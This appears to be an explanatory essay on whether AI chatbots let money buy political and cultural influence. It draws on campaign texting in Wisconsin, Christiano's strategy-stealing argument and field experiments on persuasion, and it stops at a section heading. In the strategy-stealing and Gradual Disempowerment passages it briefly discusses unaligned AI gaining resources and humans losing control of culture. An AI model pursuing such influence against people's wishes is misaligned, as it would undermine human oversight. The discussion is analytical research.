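# AI persuasion, automated advocacy and whether money can buy cultural influence

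## What it means for influence to be flexible and for money to buy it

Cultural influence is the power to shape what people notice, believe, value and accept as legitimate. Parties, companies, churches, unions and rich individuals all spend money competing for it. Money reliably buys advertisements, staff and lobbyists. It has bought belief and public support more slowly and less reliably, because people still had to write letters, knock on doors and persuade doubtful neighbours. This work, which can be called persuasive labour, depends on people who are scarce and choosy, and who often fail to convince an audience that knows who pays them. Large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do part of it. Campaign professionals, political scientists and researchers on the long-run effects of AI disagree about how far this changes what money can buy.

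Suppose a donors' fund and a union are on opposite sides of a state referendum, and each has $1 million to spend. The fund has only its money, but the union also has several thousand members whom their neighbours trust and who will hold 50,000 conversations with voters for free. If a paid conversation costs $20, each side can buy 50,000, so the union ends up with twice as many conversations as the fund. If the price falls to 20 cents, each side can buy 5 million, and the volunteers' 50,000 give the union a lead of 1 percent. In general, the union's total is 1 + pV/M times the fund's, where p is the price of a conversation, V is the number that volunteers hold and M is each side's budget. The union's percentage lead therefore shrinks towards zero as p does, even though it has as many volunteers as before and they are just as willing.

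The calculation assumes that a bought conversation is as persuasive as one with a trusted neighbour, and that voters will complete 10 million such conversations. Most of the disagreement is about those two assumptions.

Recent campaigns for Wisconsin's elected supreme court have used all three kinds of labour. In the 2025 race Elon Musk's America PAC, a political action committee (a body that raises and spends money on elections), spent more than $4.3 million on paid canvassing for the conservative candidate, Brad Schimel, who lost. Fortune (2025) reported that the canvassers would probably reach hundreds of thousands of potential supporters; if they reached 200,000, each contact cost about $21. The Working Families Party, which opposed Schimel, reported in its *WFP Memo* (2025) more than 25,605 one-to-one conversations at doors and by phone, and 36,868 postcards sent by 703 volunteers.

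A year later, a group called Defend Our Courts paid for a virtual assistant, built by the firm Convos, to text voters in the next race on behalf of the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. It texted more than 1.1 million voters and over 10,000 replied, or about one in a hundred, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). Tom Carroll, who runs Convos, promotes the product as "the greatest volunteer you've ever had", as quoted in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* A reply doesn't show that a voter changed their mind, and Taylor won so easily that the result doesn't show what effect the texts had.

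### The strategy-stealing assumption

Whether the fund can match the union is a small version of a question AI safety researchers ask about the whole future. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) supposes that unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with what people want, controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. If the AI can do more with its 1% than humans can with each of theirs, less than 99% of the universe's resources may end up going to things humans like. So Christiano assumes that for any strategy an unaligned AI might use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that gains them a similar amount of flexible influence. The humans, with AI systems of their own, only need to be able to find a plan that works as well, and don't have to spy on the AI and copy its moves.

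The figure of 99% comes from a symmetry argument in Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. In a unit-sum game, the players divide a fixed total, so their shares add up to one. The game is symmetric if its rules treat every player alike. Suppose there are 100 equal players and one of them is the rival.

1. The other 99 split up into 99 groups, each the same size as the rival.
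2. Each group, acting on its own, plays whatever policy the rival plays.
3. Since the rules treat all 100 alike, each can expect the same share, one hundredth, and the 99 together can expect ninety-nine hundredths.

More generally, for any whole number k above one, a coalition with at least (k−1)/k of the players can secure at least (k−1)/k of the total on average. The groups do not need to coordinate with one another, so the majority does not have to be better organised than the minority.

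The theorem guarantees the majority no more than its proportional share, and a reply to Taylor's post points out that in some games a coalition just short of two-thirds cannot get more than half. The majority must also know the rival's policy. Taylor raises what she calls a major problem, which is that the best way to gain resources in the real world depends on one's position, so it is unclear what it would mean to play the same policy from a different position. The union's members are a good example of a position, because a fund that hires people to knock on doors cannot hire people whom the street has known for twenty years.

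*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* gives the example of a hedge fund manager with $1 million who loses $100,000 of it to a competitor. The manager can divide the remaining $900,000 among nine small funds that invest just as the competitor does, and so expect to keep nine-tenths of the combined wealth. This fails if the manager cannot work out what the competitor is doing or lacks the staff to copy it. The gap between them then widens because growth compounds. If two firms start with the same amount and one triples its money every year while the other doubles it, the faster firm holds 88% of the total after five years.

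Christiano calls influence flexible if its holders can decide later what to do with it. He wants this flexibility because people do not yet know what they want in the long run and so should not commit to one outcome now. Money is flexible in this sense, since a million dollars in the bank can pay for a hospital this year or a newspaper next year. Making money is also his clearest example of a strategy that others can copy. An aligned AI can do whatever an unaligned one does to get rich, because customers seldom ask what a company's owner intends to do with the profit.

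Other strategies are harder to copy. One is to work mainly with people who share your values. Christiano notes that a rival can copy this only if the rival's values are at least as common, so a majority can copy it from a minority but not the reverse. Volunteering works similarly, because people volunteer for causes they already believe in. His harder case is a parliament whose obscure rules allow manoeuvres that favour one set of values, with no equivalent available to people with different values. The only remedy may be for the group as a whole to keep the option of setting up a different parliament, and he is unsure that even this would work.

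Christiano does not think the assumption is strictly true. He treats it as an approximation good enough to reason from, and lists eleven ways it could fail, two of which concern persuasion. In *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists*, Wei Dai objects that the world is not unit-sum. One model in that discussion fits campaign spending rather well, as when two campaigns outbid each other for the same advertising slots. Two players each own half a galaxy and burn some of it to compete for a second galaxy, which they divide in proportion to what each has burned. Each player's best choice is to burn half of its holdings. They then split the second galaxy evenly, as they could have done without burning anything.

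Ryan Greenblatt replies in the same thread that, if alignment is solved, the contest is mostly unit-sum for people who care mainly about long-run resources. An election for a single seat is also close to unit-sum, since one side's gain is the other's loss. Public trust is different because rival campaigns can use it up for everyone.

### Convertibility and the three things a buyer may want

Convertibility is how easily someone can turn one resource into another, in this case money into cultural influence. It covers the price, the time the exchange takes and the risk of getting nothing. Non-convertibility means that law, custom or practical obstacles prevent the exchange or make it slow or inefficient. Michael Walzer and other theorists of separate spheres think some non-convertibility is worth defending.

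How much of Christiano's reasoning about money applies to influence depends on how easily money can buy influence. If money could freely buy every kind of influence, groups with equal budgets would have equal influence, and each could match the other's plans. The strategy-stealing assumption would then be closer to the truth, and the union's volunteers would be worth only what it costs to replace them. If money converts poorly into influence, the union keeps an advantage that no rival can buy. But so do demagogues and anyone else with a personal hold on followers, so poor conversion is not clearly good.

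"Influence" also lumps together three purchases that have little in common.

Attention means being noticed, and money has always been an effective way to get it. A shop buys attention when it rents a billboard, and so does a campaign when it texts a million phones.

Influence over opinion means being believed. A party that pays a canvasser to change a voter's mind is trying to buy this kind of influence, but the results are uncertain. Before Wisconsin's 2025 Supreme Court election, some trackers projected spending of more than $70 million on the race. An expert who spoke to Wisconsin Public Radio doubted that the advertising would "move the needle very much", though he added that a small shift could be enough in a state so evenly divided.

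Legitimacy means being seen to have real and rightful support. A petition, for example, carries weight because people believe the signers mean it. In March 2025, America PAC offered registered Wisconsin voters $100 each to sign a petition against "activist judges" (Wisconsin Public Radio, *Ahead of Wisconsin Supreme Court election, Elon Musk PAC offers cash*, 2025). The money could produce signatures, but it is less clear that it could produce legitimacy, because a reader who learns about the payments has good reason to discount the names. Disclosing payment does much less to reduce attention, since people look at billboards even though they know somebody paid for them.

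### Why money has been a poor buyer

Five obstacles have kept the exchange rate low:

- Talent is scarce and hard for outsiders to recognise. A donor who cannot tell a good speech from a dull one will often hire the wrong writer, or fall back on credentials, which shrinks the pool further.
- Some people refuse. Gifted organisers often care more about the cause than the fee. Suppliers can refuse too: Josh Justice, who heads the texting company Peerly, told NPR that he does not think it ethical to use generative AI to communicate with voters.
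- Audiences distrust paid or anonymous speech. Stefanie Party, a voter in Cleveland, said of the texts she gets that even if an AI offers her personalised information she has "no idea who's on the other side of that".
- Attention is limited. Party receives up to five political texts a day. Jessica Alter of Tech for Campaigns, a non-profit that helps Democrats with digital marketing, says such texts worked until campaigns overused them.
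- The law forbids some purchases. In Wisconsin nobody may offer a person anything of value for voting or not voting, which may explain why America PAC paid for signatures. The election scholar Barry Burden thought the offer skirted the edge of legality, while Michael Maistelman, a lawyer who has represented Democrats, thought it more clearly illegal.

Of these obstacles, language models most directly affect talent and refusal, because a campaign can run as many copies of a chatbot as it can pay for. Carroll says his chatbot will answer within 30 seconds in any language. Language models don't give voters any more time, and they may well deepen distrust, particularly where the law requires disclosure. California and North Dakota require campaigns to tell recipients in the first message if they are talking to a virtual assistant.

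### Three disputes

People disagree about whether AI lowers the obstacles enough to matter, but campaigns are at least willing to try it. Convos worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and was aiming for more than 100 in 2026. By the end of October, CBS News's *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) described a growing number of midterm campaigns that text voters through chatbots. Vector Political, a competitor of Convos, told NPR that it had sent 2.5 million messages in the year and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, so about one text in a hundred led to a conversation. Its partner Marty Santalucia says some people talk to the software for hours. Alter counters that rescuing "channels that people already hate" is a poor use of AI. Both could be right if a few voters will talk at length to a chatbot and the rest delete the message.

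A second dispute is over who gains if the obstacles fall. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* raises the possibility that AI will help candidates with small budgets reach more people. Ace Parsi, an underdog Democrat in West Virginia, is that sort of candidate. He told CBS News that he is "personally pretty against AI", but his team uses the chatbots. The example of the union and the fund suggests the opposite once their budgets differ. If the union has $100,000 and the fund has $1 million, the union's volunteers put it ahead at $20 a conversation, by 55,000 conversations to 50,000. At 20 cents, the union trails by 550,000 to 5 million, because the ratio of the totals gets closer to the ratio of the budgets as persuasion gets cheaper. The union could still compete if voters stop listening after the first few conversations, since most of the fund's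 5 million would then be wasted and the union's 550,000 might be enough.

The last dispute is whether influence bought in this way is flexible in Christiano's sense. A vote for Chris Taylor in an April election can't be used for anything else. Convos also gives its clients what it learns about voters' worries from thousands of conversations, and that information stays useful for longer. The union's influence is not fully flexible either, since its members would walk out if their leaders told them to campaign for the other side. A chatbot's owner can switch it to a new cause the next day, but the voters it persuaded last time may not support that cause.

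## The view that AI lets money buy influence more directly

In a December 2024 essay, L Rudolf L argued that AI will make money more powerful, whereas many people expect money to matter less once AI can do everything. A revised version is now part of The Intelligence Curse, a series about what happens to people's bargaining power when AI can do their jobs. His argument starts with how hard it is to buy good work today.

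He argues that it is easy to buy factories and data centres but hard to buy the best people. Talented people are rare, hard for outsiders to judge and often unwilling to be bought, and a campaign meets the same obstacles when it hires. A founder with a deep conviction would probably make a poor employee anyway. His first version used Blue Origin and SpaceX as an example. Jeff Bezos had $4.7 billion in 2000, the year Blue Origin began, and for most of its history the company had much more money than SpaceX, but SpaceX still beat it easily.

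L Rudolf L then supposes that AI can do nearly all paid work better, faster and cheaper than people. Today, investors chase a single star researcher whose success has made the talent visible. If the star is an AI, everyone who can pay for the computing gets a copy. The price of talent also falls, because an AI costs less than an employee and the copies compete with one another. And AIs, he writes, "exist specifically so that they can be trivially bought out". He allows that their training sets some limits, so AI developers' rules could become a new form of refusal. He also concedes that buyers may find it hard to judge which AI is best, but once somebody has found a good one, nobody else needs to repeat the search.

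He concludes that people who own capital when this happens will keep their lead permanently. Newcomers have usually beaten the rich by being better at something, but after this change the rich could buy that ability in any quantity.

### Writers, organisers, canvassers and lobbyists

Judging talent is especially hard for political campaigns. Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024) describes a study in which Joshua Kalla and his coauthors asked campaign professionals and members of the public to predict how well 172 messages on 21 political issues would work. The professionals did no better than the public. A donor who pays for an experienced consultant may therefore get no better judgement about which message to send. With a language model, the donor can order hundreds of drafts, try them on small samples of voters and spend the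 advertising budget on whichever does best, without anyone having to recognise a good writer. The drafts still have to change some minds, and *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* gives evidence that they can, though how many minds they change is a separate question.

Organisers are harder to replace, because their main job is to get other people to give up their free time. L Rudolf L suggests that venture capital funds could one day turn money directly into hundreds of AI-run start-ups, without having to find founders. A donor might similarly launch hundreds of advocacy groups and keep funding the few that attracted members, but the members would still have to be real people. Zohran Mamdani's campaign for mayor of New York used chatbots to organise volunteers and attract social media influencers, according to KSL. In that case the software made the campaign's existing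 supporters more useful, which helps most when a campaign has many of them.

Someone who pays canvassers can't see whether they do the work. Elon Musk's America PAC spent about $200 million helping to elect Donald Trump in 2024, and Fortune (2024) considered door knocking arguably its most effective activity. But The Guardian found that many paid canvassers had claimed visits they never made, and Wired reported that some faced threats over quotas they could not meet. The Independent reported that in a single week the canvassers' own app flagged about 24% of door knocks in Arizona and 25% in Nevada as suspicious. If a quarter of the knocks never happened, each real one cost the PAC a third more than it thought.

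A chatbot leaves a transcript that its buyer can check, and it doesn't require local recruits. Wisconsin Public Radio reported that Defend Our Courts, the group behind the texts in Wisconsin's 2026 court race, had raised $5 million for three justices in Pennsylvania the year before. With a chatbot, the group could talk with undecided voters in a new state without first recruiting people there.

Most voters ignore such texts. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political told NPR that 5 to 10% of recipients reply and that 10 to 20% of those go on to exchange ten or more texts, so a thousand texts produce between 5 and 20 long conversations. Paying a canvasser to knock on a thousand doors for 20 conversations would be prohibitively expensive, but an unanswered text costs very little. Nathan Rifkin, whose company Scale to Win provides organising technology to progressives, worries that chatbots will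 give out false information, or that people will get them to say "pretty horrific things" in the candidate's voice.

The argument applies to only part of a lobbyist's job. A model can draft amendments and briefings for any client, but a lobbyist also sells access to officials they have known for years, and those relationships can't be copied with software.

L Rudolf L himself expects politics to be among the fields that AI affects least, because most people probably want a human to do the job and politicians make the rules about what AI may do. He is less sure about the details, since AI-generated avatars may be charismatic and many voters dislike politicians. Cheaper campaigning could help candidates with little money, but it could help the rich more if the best AI is too expensive for everyone else. His expectation about politics only partly limits his argument, because it concerns who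 can rise to power through a political career. Voters can insist on a human candidate without checking whether AI wrote the campaign leaflets.

He expects larger effects from changes in which ideas spread. Writers such as Keynes, Hayek and John Stuart Mill had influence partly because people who can produce a whole worldview are rare. If AI produces many worldviews, he suspects that none will stand out. A donor could then commission a hundred manifestos without getting people to talk about any of them.

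### What happens to a volunteer's advantage

Volunteers can be a very large resource, one that money could not quickly match. By January 2012, Barack Obama's re-election campaign was making nearly a million volunteer phone calls a week because it still had the lists of people who had helped in 2008. Most presidential campaigns struggle to find volunteers as they move from state to state.

Suppose influence is proportional to effort. Group A has 1,000 volunteer hours and $10,000, and group B has 100 volunteer hours and $100,000. Both spend all their money on more hours at the same price.

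| Price of a bought hour | A's total hours | B's total hours | B's share of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1,100 | 1,100 | 50% |
| $10 | 2,000 | 10,100 | 83% |
| $1 | 11,000 | 100,100 | 90% |

At $100 an hour, A's volunteers do work that would cost $100,000 to buy, ten times A's budget. At $1 the same work would cost $1,000. If p is the price of an hour, B's share is

(100,000 + 100p) / (110,000 + 1,100p).

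When the price is very high, this is close to 9%, B's share of the volunteers. As the price falls towards zero, it approaches 91%, B's share of the money. Most of the rise has happened by the time the price falls to $10 an hour.

Equal access to AI doesn't prevent this. In *Weaponising AI*, Olejnik (2026) imagines a local candidate whose persuasion system runs on one laptop at minimal cost, and he expects access to such tools to become broadly equal unless somebody restricts it. A and B have equal access in the example because they pay the same price for the same hours, but B buys ten times as many. Extra hours might eventually stop helping, as in some models of contests, and then A would do better.

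As with the union and the fund, the result depends on a bought hour being as good as a volunteer's. If it is worth only a fraction q of a volunteer's hour, its effective price is p/q. An hour of chatbot time that costs $1 but persuades only a hundredth as well is equivalent to a $100 hour from someone as good as a volunteer, and the two groups are back at 50% each. If it persuades a tenth as well, B has 83%. If voters ignore bought persuasion, q is zero and B is left with its 9%. AI can therefore be much worse than a volunteer and still help B, provided that its price has fallen by a larger factor than its quality.

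Early field experiments suggested that q was close to zero for paid phone calls, because only calls from volunteers raised turnout. Nickerson (2007), in *Quality Is Job One*, suspected that the difference came from the quality of the calls rather than from whether the callers were paid. During the 2002 congressional elections, he ran professional and volunteer phone banks at the same time in a randomised experiment with more than 100,000 people. This time, only the professional calls raised turnout. Tone and timing appeared to matter more than the specific message, and the effect faded considerably with time.

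This is good evidence against the idea that volunteers succeed simply because they are unpaid. A buyer who supervises the work properly can match or beat them, and software can control pace and timing well. But Nickerson measured whether people voted, which is easier to change than whom they vote for, and all his callers were human, so we can't infer q for a chatbot from his experiment.

### Losing the people who can refuse

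A buyer who relies on people to do the work needs their consent. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that this dependence has helped keep economies, states and cultures roughly in line with what people want. Soldiers and police can refuse an order. Workers can avoid an industry they think is harmful, and a new stigma can severely limit its ability to hire. If AI does the work, harmful industries can easily get competent labour.

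Persuasion has depended on consent in the same way. A company that wants the public to believe a dangerous product is safe needs people to write the advertisements and put its case to legislators. Some of the people it approaches will refuse, and others will want more money. This has never stopped a rich and determined buyer. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to influence both policy and public attitudes. But refusal made such campaigns more expensive and probably worse, since the people who refuse may include the best writers.

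With AI, a campaign needs fewer people to agree to help it. Ace Parsi, the West Virginia candidate who opposes AI but uses chatbots, told CBS News that using them was probably the most complicated decision of his campaign. Once he and his team had decided, they didn't have to persuade any canvassers, and neither would a candidate with worse intentions.

Kulveit and colleagues make a broader argument about culture, treating beliefs, customs and works of art as competing to spread. Until now, all of these have needed people to pass them on. Useful ideas tended to spread because they helped the communities that held them, and very harmful ones tended to disappear when their communities failed. Kulveit and colleagues consider this an imperfect safeguard and think AI could weaken it, because AI can create, transmit and select ideas without any person taking part.

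Companies already shape culture by advertising, supporting the arts and buying media outlets, and AI would give them workers who don't object. But the authors worry mainly that culture will slip out of everyone's control, in which case the rich may not get the culture they pay for. They give the example of Sydney, an emotionally volatile character that emerged from Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023 and gained influence that nobody had bought. Users and journalists wrote about Sydney so much that it entered the training data of later models, and models from other companies now fall into the same character after a few lines of prompting. The authors also cite Beren Millidge's point that owning capital may not be enough to keep power when technology changes fast. The English landed aristocracy, for example, began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs.

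A buyer can use AI to replace the people who make culture, but still faces a human audience that may not be interested. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to become an audience as well, but an election campaign cannot rely on an AI audience, because only people vote.

### Public opinion as something to choose

Kunievsky (2025), in *Polarization by Design*, asks what powerful people would do if they could change public opinion cheaply. States and parties have had only blunt, slow tools, such as school curricula and public broadcasting, so they mostly had to accept public opinion as it was. In his model, an elite prefers one of two policies and needs the support of half the public to enact it. Enacting it is worth a fixed amount, H, to the elite. The cost of shifting opinion rises faster than the size of the shift, so the first few people are much cheaper to persuade than the last few.

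If the elite considers only the present decision, it raises support to one half when doing so costs less than H, and otherwise spends nothing. The model allows many cost curves. If, for example, shifting support by x costs kx², the largest shift worth buying is √(H/k). When k is 100 times H, that shift is 10 percentage points, so the elite can enact a policy that 40% of people support. If the price falls by three-quarters, the shift doubles to 20 points and 30% support is enough. If the price instead falls by 96%, the shift is 50 points, and the elite can enact a policy that nobody supported to begin with.

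An elite that expects its aims to change has a reason to keep the public divided, because a small push can tip opinion either way when it is split almost evenly. Kunievsky finds that an elite without rivals therefore moves opinion towards an even split or leaves it alone. When two opposed elites alternate in power, each may prefer to push support well past one half, where the other would find it expensive to reverse.

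Kunievsky assumes, rather than shows, that enough spending will move public opinion, and asks where elites would then want it to be. The costs in his model include schooling, censorship and payments to supporters as well as messages. His results therefore describe what would follow if AI made persuasion cheap enough. How far the cost would have to fall depends on how quickly persuasion gets more expensive after the most easily persuaded people have been won over.

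### Whatever stays scarce

A reader of L Rudolf L's essay objected that when one thing becomes cheap, value moves to whatever is still scarce. If anyone can buy labour, the important differences will be between people who control bottlenecks, such as chip factories, electricity and rare minerals, and people who don't. That could divide the rich instead of strengthening them all. The reader also thought that AI would reduce inequality at first. A rich litigant can now exhaust a poor one with paperwork, but a competent person with a chatbot might keep up.

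L Rudolf L agreed about the courtroom and called it a big positive effect of AI. On bottlenecks, he replied that chip factories and power stations are capital too. The reader answered that ice cream trucks are also capital, but owning one doesn't help if the owners of refineries have the power. They were partly arguing about different things. L Rudolf L's argument requires only that money can buy the scarce resource, while the reader doubts that everyone who is rich today will be able to get it.

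The scarce things in cultural influence would include people's attention and control of the platforms where they spend it, and money can buy both. Kulveit and colleagues note that companies with large investments in advanced AI already own most of the largest social media sites. So L Rudolf L's reply works well here, although buying influence this way favours a few very rich owners over an ordinary donor, who has to rent space from them.

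Money buys trust less effectively than it buys arguments. A donor can pay a respected neighbour to speak for a cause, or hire a lobbyist whom a senator has known for twenty years, but the donor does not own that respect or friendship and may lose it by using it too openly. If cheap AI makes arguments plentiful and trust becomes the main limit on influence, people whom others already trust will be able to charge more for their help, though some will still refuse.

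## The view that persuasion stays hard to buy

Sceptics reply that attention and trust were the main limits on persuasion long before AI, so making arguments cheaper to produce will change little. Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, expect AI to reinforce people's existing habits more than it changes how they understand politics. They think most people will still follow little political news, and that changing public opinion durably on a large scale will still be difficult. They expect larger effects elsewhere, since AI makes production and monitoring easier for groups with few resources, and governments that control AI development may build their preferred account of events into the models.

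### Attention, trust and demand

Simon and Altay (2025) set out the sceptics' reasoning at length in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Content can change a vote only if somebody makes it and a voter sees it and finds it convincing. AI has cut the cost of making it. But voters have limited time, campaign messages compete with entertainment and each other, and platforms still charge for delivery. If a campaign spends $10,000 making an advertisement and $90,000 showing it, making it for free would let the campaign show it only about 11% more often. Text messages cost much less to deliver, but voters can ignore them, as most did in Wisconsin.

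Voters also judge a message by who sends it. In Simon and Altay's example, a poor-quality phone video shared by the BBC will have much more impact than a polished one shared by an ordinary user, because viewers trust the BBC to have checked it. AI can improve the video but can hardly make the sender more trustworthy. People don't yet trust chatbots much either. In a survey that Simon and Altay cite, 27% of people trusted generative AI for news and information about politics.

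Simon and Altay's argument about demand applies mainly to false information. People with unfavourable views of vaccines are much more likely than others to visit vaccine-sceptical websites, and those websites existed before chatbots. Producing more such material has an effect only if people want more than they can already find. Simon and Altay accept that AI content could matter more on subjects where little else is available.

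Simon and Altay also doubt that friendly chatbots will change many people's politics, because even spouses rarely change each other's. Couples tend to agree about politics mostly because people choose partners who already share their views. The comparison with chatbots is weaker than it looks, since spouses rarely present each other with researched arguments. Simon and Altay accept that conversations with language models can change opinions on subjects from conspiracy theories to climate change, but object that researchers paid the participants to have those conversations.

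Evidence from the elections of 2023 and 2024 gives the sceptics some support. Researchers who examined 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages in India found AI-generated content in fewer than two dozen. Meta reported that AI accounted for less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers identified on its platforms during the 2024 elections. Simon and Altay conclude that the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects on elections but not subtler ones.

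That record is a poor guide to how well AI persuades, because most campaigns in 2024 didn't use it for persuasion. A report from the Democratic-aligned group Higher Ground Labs found that most American campaign teams limited AI to low-stakes tasks such as drafting emails and social media posts. By the 2026 midterms, however, chatbots were holding conversations with voters.

### Why so little money goes into politics

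In 1972 the economist Gordon Tullock asked why there was so little money in American politics. Campaigns spent about $200 million, while the public spending and regulation supposedly at stake were worth hundreds of billions. If donations could buy policy, companies should have given far more.

*Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2002) found the same gap three decades later. Defence contractors and people associated with them gave $13.2 million in 2000, when the government spent about $134 billion on defence procurement, roughly $10,000 for every dollar donated. Estimates for the sugar industry implied that $192,000 in donations had saved a subsidy worth more than $5 billion over five years. If donations earned such returns, every company should have given as much as the law allowed. Yet 40% of the 500 largest American companies had no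 political action committee, and only 4% of the committees' donations to congressional candidates came near the legal limit of $10,000.

One explanation is that the returns were not real. Ansolabehere and colleagues surveyed nearly 40 articles on whether donations change how members of Congress vote. In three out of four instances, donations had no statistically significant effect or were associated with less support for the donor's position. These studies are hard to interpret because business groups tend to give to legislators who already agree with them.

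They therefore analyzed for themselves how often members of the House of Representatives voted with the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, between 1978 and 1994. The Chamber scores each member from 0 to 100.

- With controls for a member's party and district, an extra $60,000 from corporate committees changed the score by at most 2 points. Replacing the member with one from the other party changed it by more than 30.
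- When they compared each member only with the same member at other times, the effect of donations disappeared.

Ansolabehere and colleagues conclude that most donors are consumers rather than investors. About 21 million Americans gave money in the 2000 elections, an average of $115 each, and few could have expected a personal return. The researchers compare these gifts to public radio donations. In governors' elections, campaign spending rose roughly in proportion to people's incomes. Once the researchers accounted for income, they found that campaigns did not attract more money in states where the government spent more.

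This is only indirect evidence about cultural influence, because it concerns what donations buy from legislators rather than what advertising buys from the public. It does suggest that companies with billions at stake didn't believe campaign money could buy them much. But a company that pays to save a subsidy shares the benefit with all its competitors, so it may give little even when giving works. Interest groups also spent about ten times as much on lobbying in 1997 and 1998 as on donations through their committees, so they thought some kinds of influence were worth buying. Companies in 2000 were also judging the methods and prices of the time.

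### What happens when campaigns contact voters

Field experiments directly test how well campaigns persuade the public. A campaign chooses the voters it wants to persuade, and researchers pick some of them at random to receive a visit, a call or a leaflet. The researchers use surveys or precinct results to compare how those voters and the rest vote. A rival campaign can't hide the effect by responding, because it doesn't know which voters are in which group.

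In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined the results of 40 such studies and added nine of their own. The table gives the average effects in the 40 existing studies, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Contest and timing | Average effect | Range |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
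| General election, earlier contact, measured immediately | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primary election | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measure | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

The first row shows the famous result. Close to a general election, contact persuades about one voter in 800 on the best estimate and one in 175 on the most optimistic. Kalla and Broockman regard this as zero for practical purposes and explain it by party labels and timing. Most voters now agree with their own party on most issues, so a new fact about a candidate seldom gives them a reason to switch. By the last weeks, they have also heard most of what the campaigns have to say and remembered as much of it as they want to.

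The earlier studies of face-to-face contact were too imprecise to settle much, so Kalla and Broockman ran new ones with the canvassing organisation Working America in 2015 and 2016. These increased the statistical evidence on personal contact more than tenfold, and the average effect was again zero. The same organisation did change votes in a primary and a special election, so incompetent canvassing doesn't explain the result. Nor does voters having heard too many canvassers, since the vast majority had received no other persuasive visit.

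Kalla and Broockman's result is much narrower than the claim that money can't buy opinion. On ballot measures, which have no party labels, campaign contact persuaded about three voters in 100, about 25 times as many as in general elections. The contest between the union and the donors' fund was a referendum, the kind of vote where the experiments suggest a campaign can buy support.

Persuading even one voter in 800 may be worthwhile if contact is cheap enough. At $20 a conversation, each persuaded voter costs $16,000. At 20 cents, with the same effect, the cost is $160. But a campaign that talked to every voter in a state with 4 million voters would still persuade only 5,000 of them, whatever it paid per conversation. The true effect may also be zero, in which case a lower price wouldn't help.

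Online advertising is already a very cheap way to deliver messages. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) tested an eight-month programme of social media advertising against Donald Trump during the 2020 presidential election. The experiment cost $8.9 million and, according to Simon and Altay, showed an average of 754 advertisements to each of about 1.7 million people, which works out at less than a cent per advertisement. It did not raise or lower turnout on average, though it had small effects that differed between groups of voters. The experiment measured whether people voted, so it doesn't tell us how many changed their minds about the candidates.

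### How people react to outreach by AI

A campaign that uses AI may also lose goodwill. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) ran the same experiment in the United States and the United Kingdom in February and March 2026, with 1,800 people in each country. Participants named a political or social issue that mattered to them, then read a description of a campaign that disagreed with them and wanted to talk. Depending on the version, the campaign would use either a person or an AI chatbot, and it would aim either to inform or to persuade.

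Participants rated the outreach on seven-point scales. The table shows how much the average rating changed when the described outreach used a chatbot instead of a person, and when it aimed to persuade instead of inform.

| Rating | Chatbot: US / UK | Persuasion: US / UK |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | +0.02 / −0.03 | −0.18 / −0.23 |
| Threat to freedom of opinion | +0.19 / +0.27 | +0.87 / +0.79 |
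| Acceptability | −0.58 / −0.55 | −0.50 / −0.57 |
| Positive impact | −0.44 / −0.31 | −0.30 / −0.31 |
| Intention to avoid future campaign contact | +0.38 / +0.50 | +0.42 / +0.56 |
| Negative view of the organisation | +0.55 / +0.48 | +0.38 / +0.40 |

All the differences are statistically significant except three on willingness to take part, namely the two for chatbots and the American one for persuasion. People saw persuasion as a much greater threat to their freedom than the use of AI, but they held the use of AI against the organisation behind it more than they did persuasion. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that people dislike being pushed and, separately, think a machine doesn't belong in a political conversation.

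In the US, the penalties for using AI and for trying to persuade added together when a chatbot did the persuading. In the UK, they partly overlapped on four of the six ratings. The researchers had expected the combination to be worse than the sum of the two. The penalty for AI was generally largest when the campaign offered only information, which is a problem for civic groups that hope a neutral chatbot will seem harmless.

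Participants in the experiment only read descriptions, and none of them talked to a chatbot or decided whether to answer a real text. The campaign always disagreed with the participant about something important, so the penalties may be smaller when a chatbot comes from the participant's own side. Participants were also told that the campaign was using AI. Voters would be told too under laws that require disclosure, but a campaign that hides its use of AI might avoid the penalty until somebody finds out.

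The results support the sceptics' claims about legitimacy more than their claims about changing opinion. People thought worse of a campaign that used a chatbot, but they were no less willing to talk to it, perhaps because few wanted to talk to an opposing campaign anyway. People who disapprove of a campaign's use of AI may still be persuaded by it. PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* describes an experiment in which messages changed people's views of policies by almost 10 percentage points on average. Labelling the messages as written by an AI or an expert made no difference, even though most participants believed the labels. A campaign could therefore change people's views while damaging its own reputation.

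### Poor methods or a hard problem

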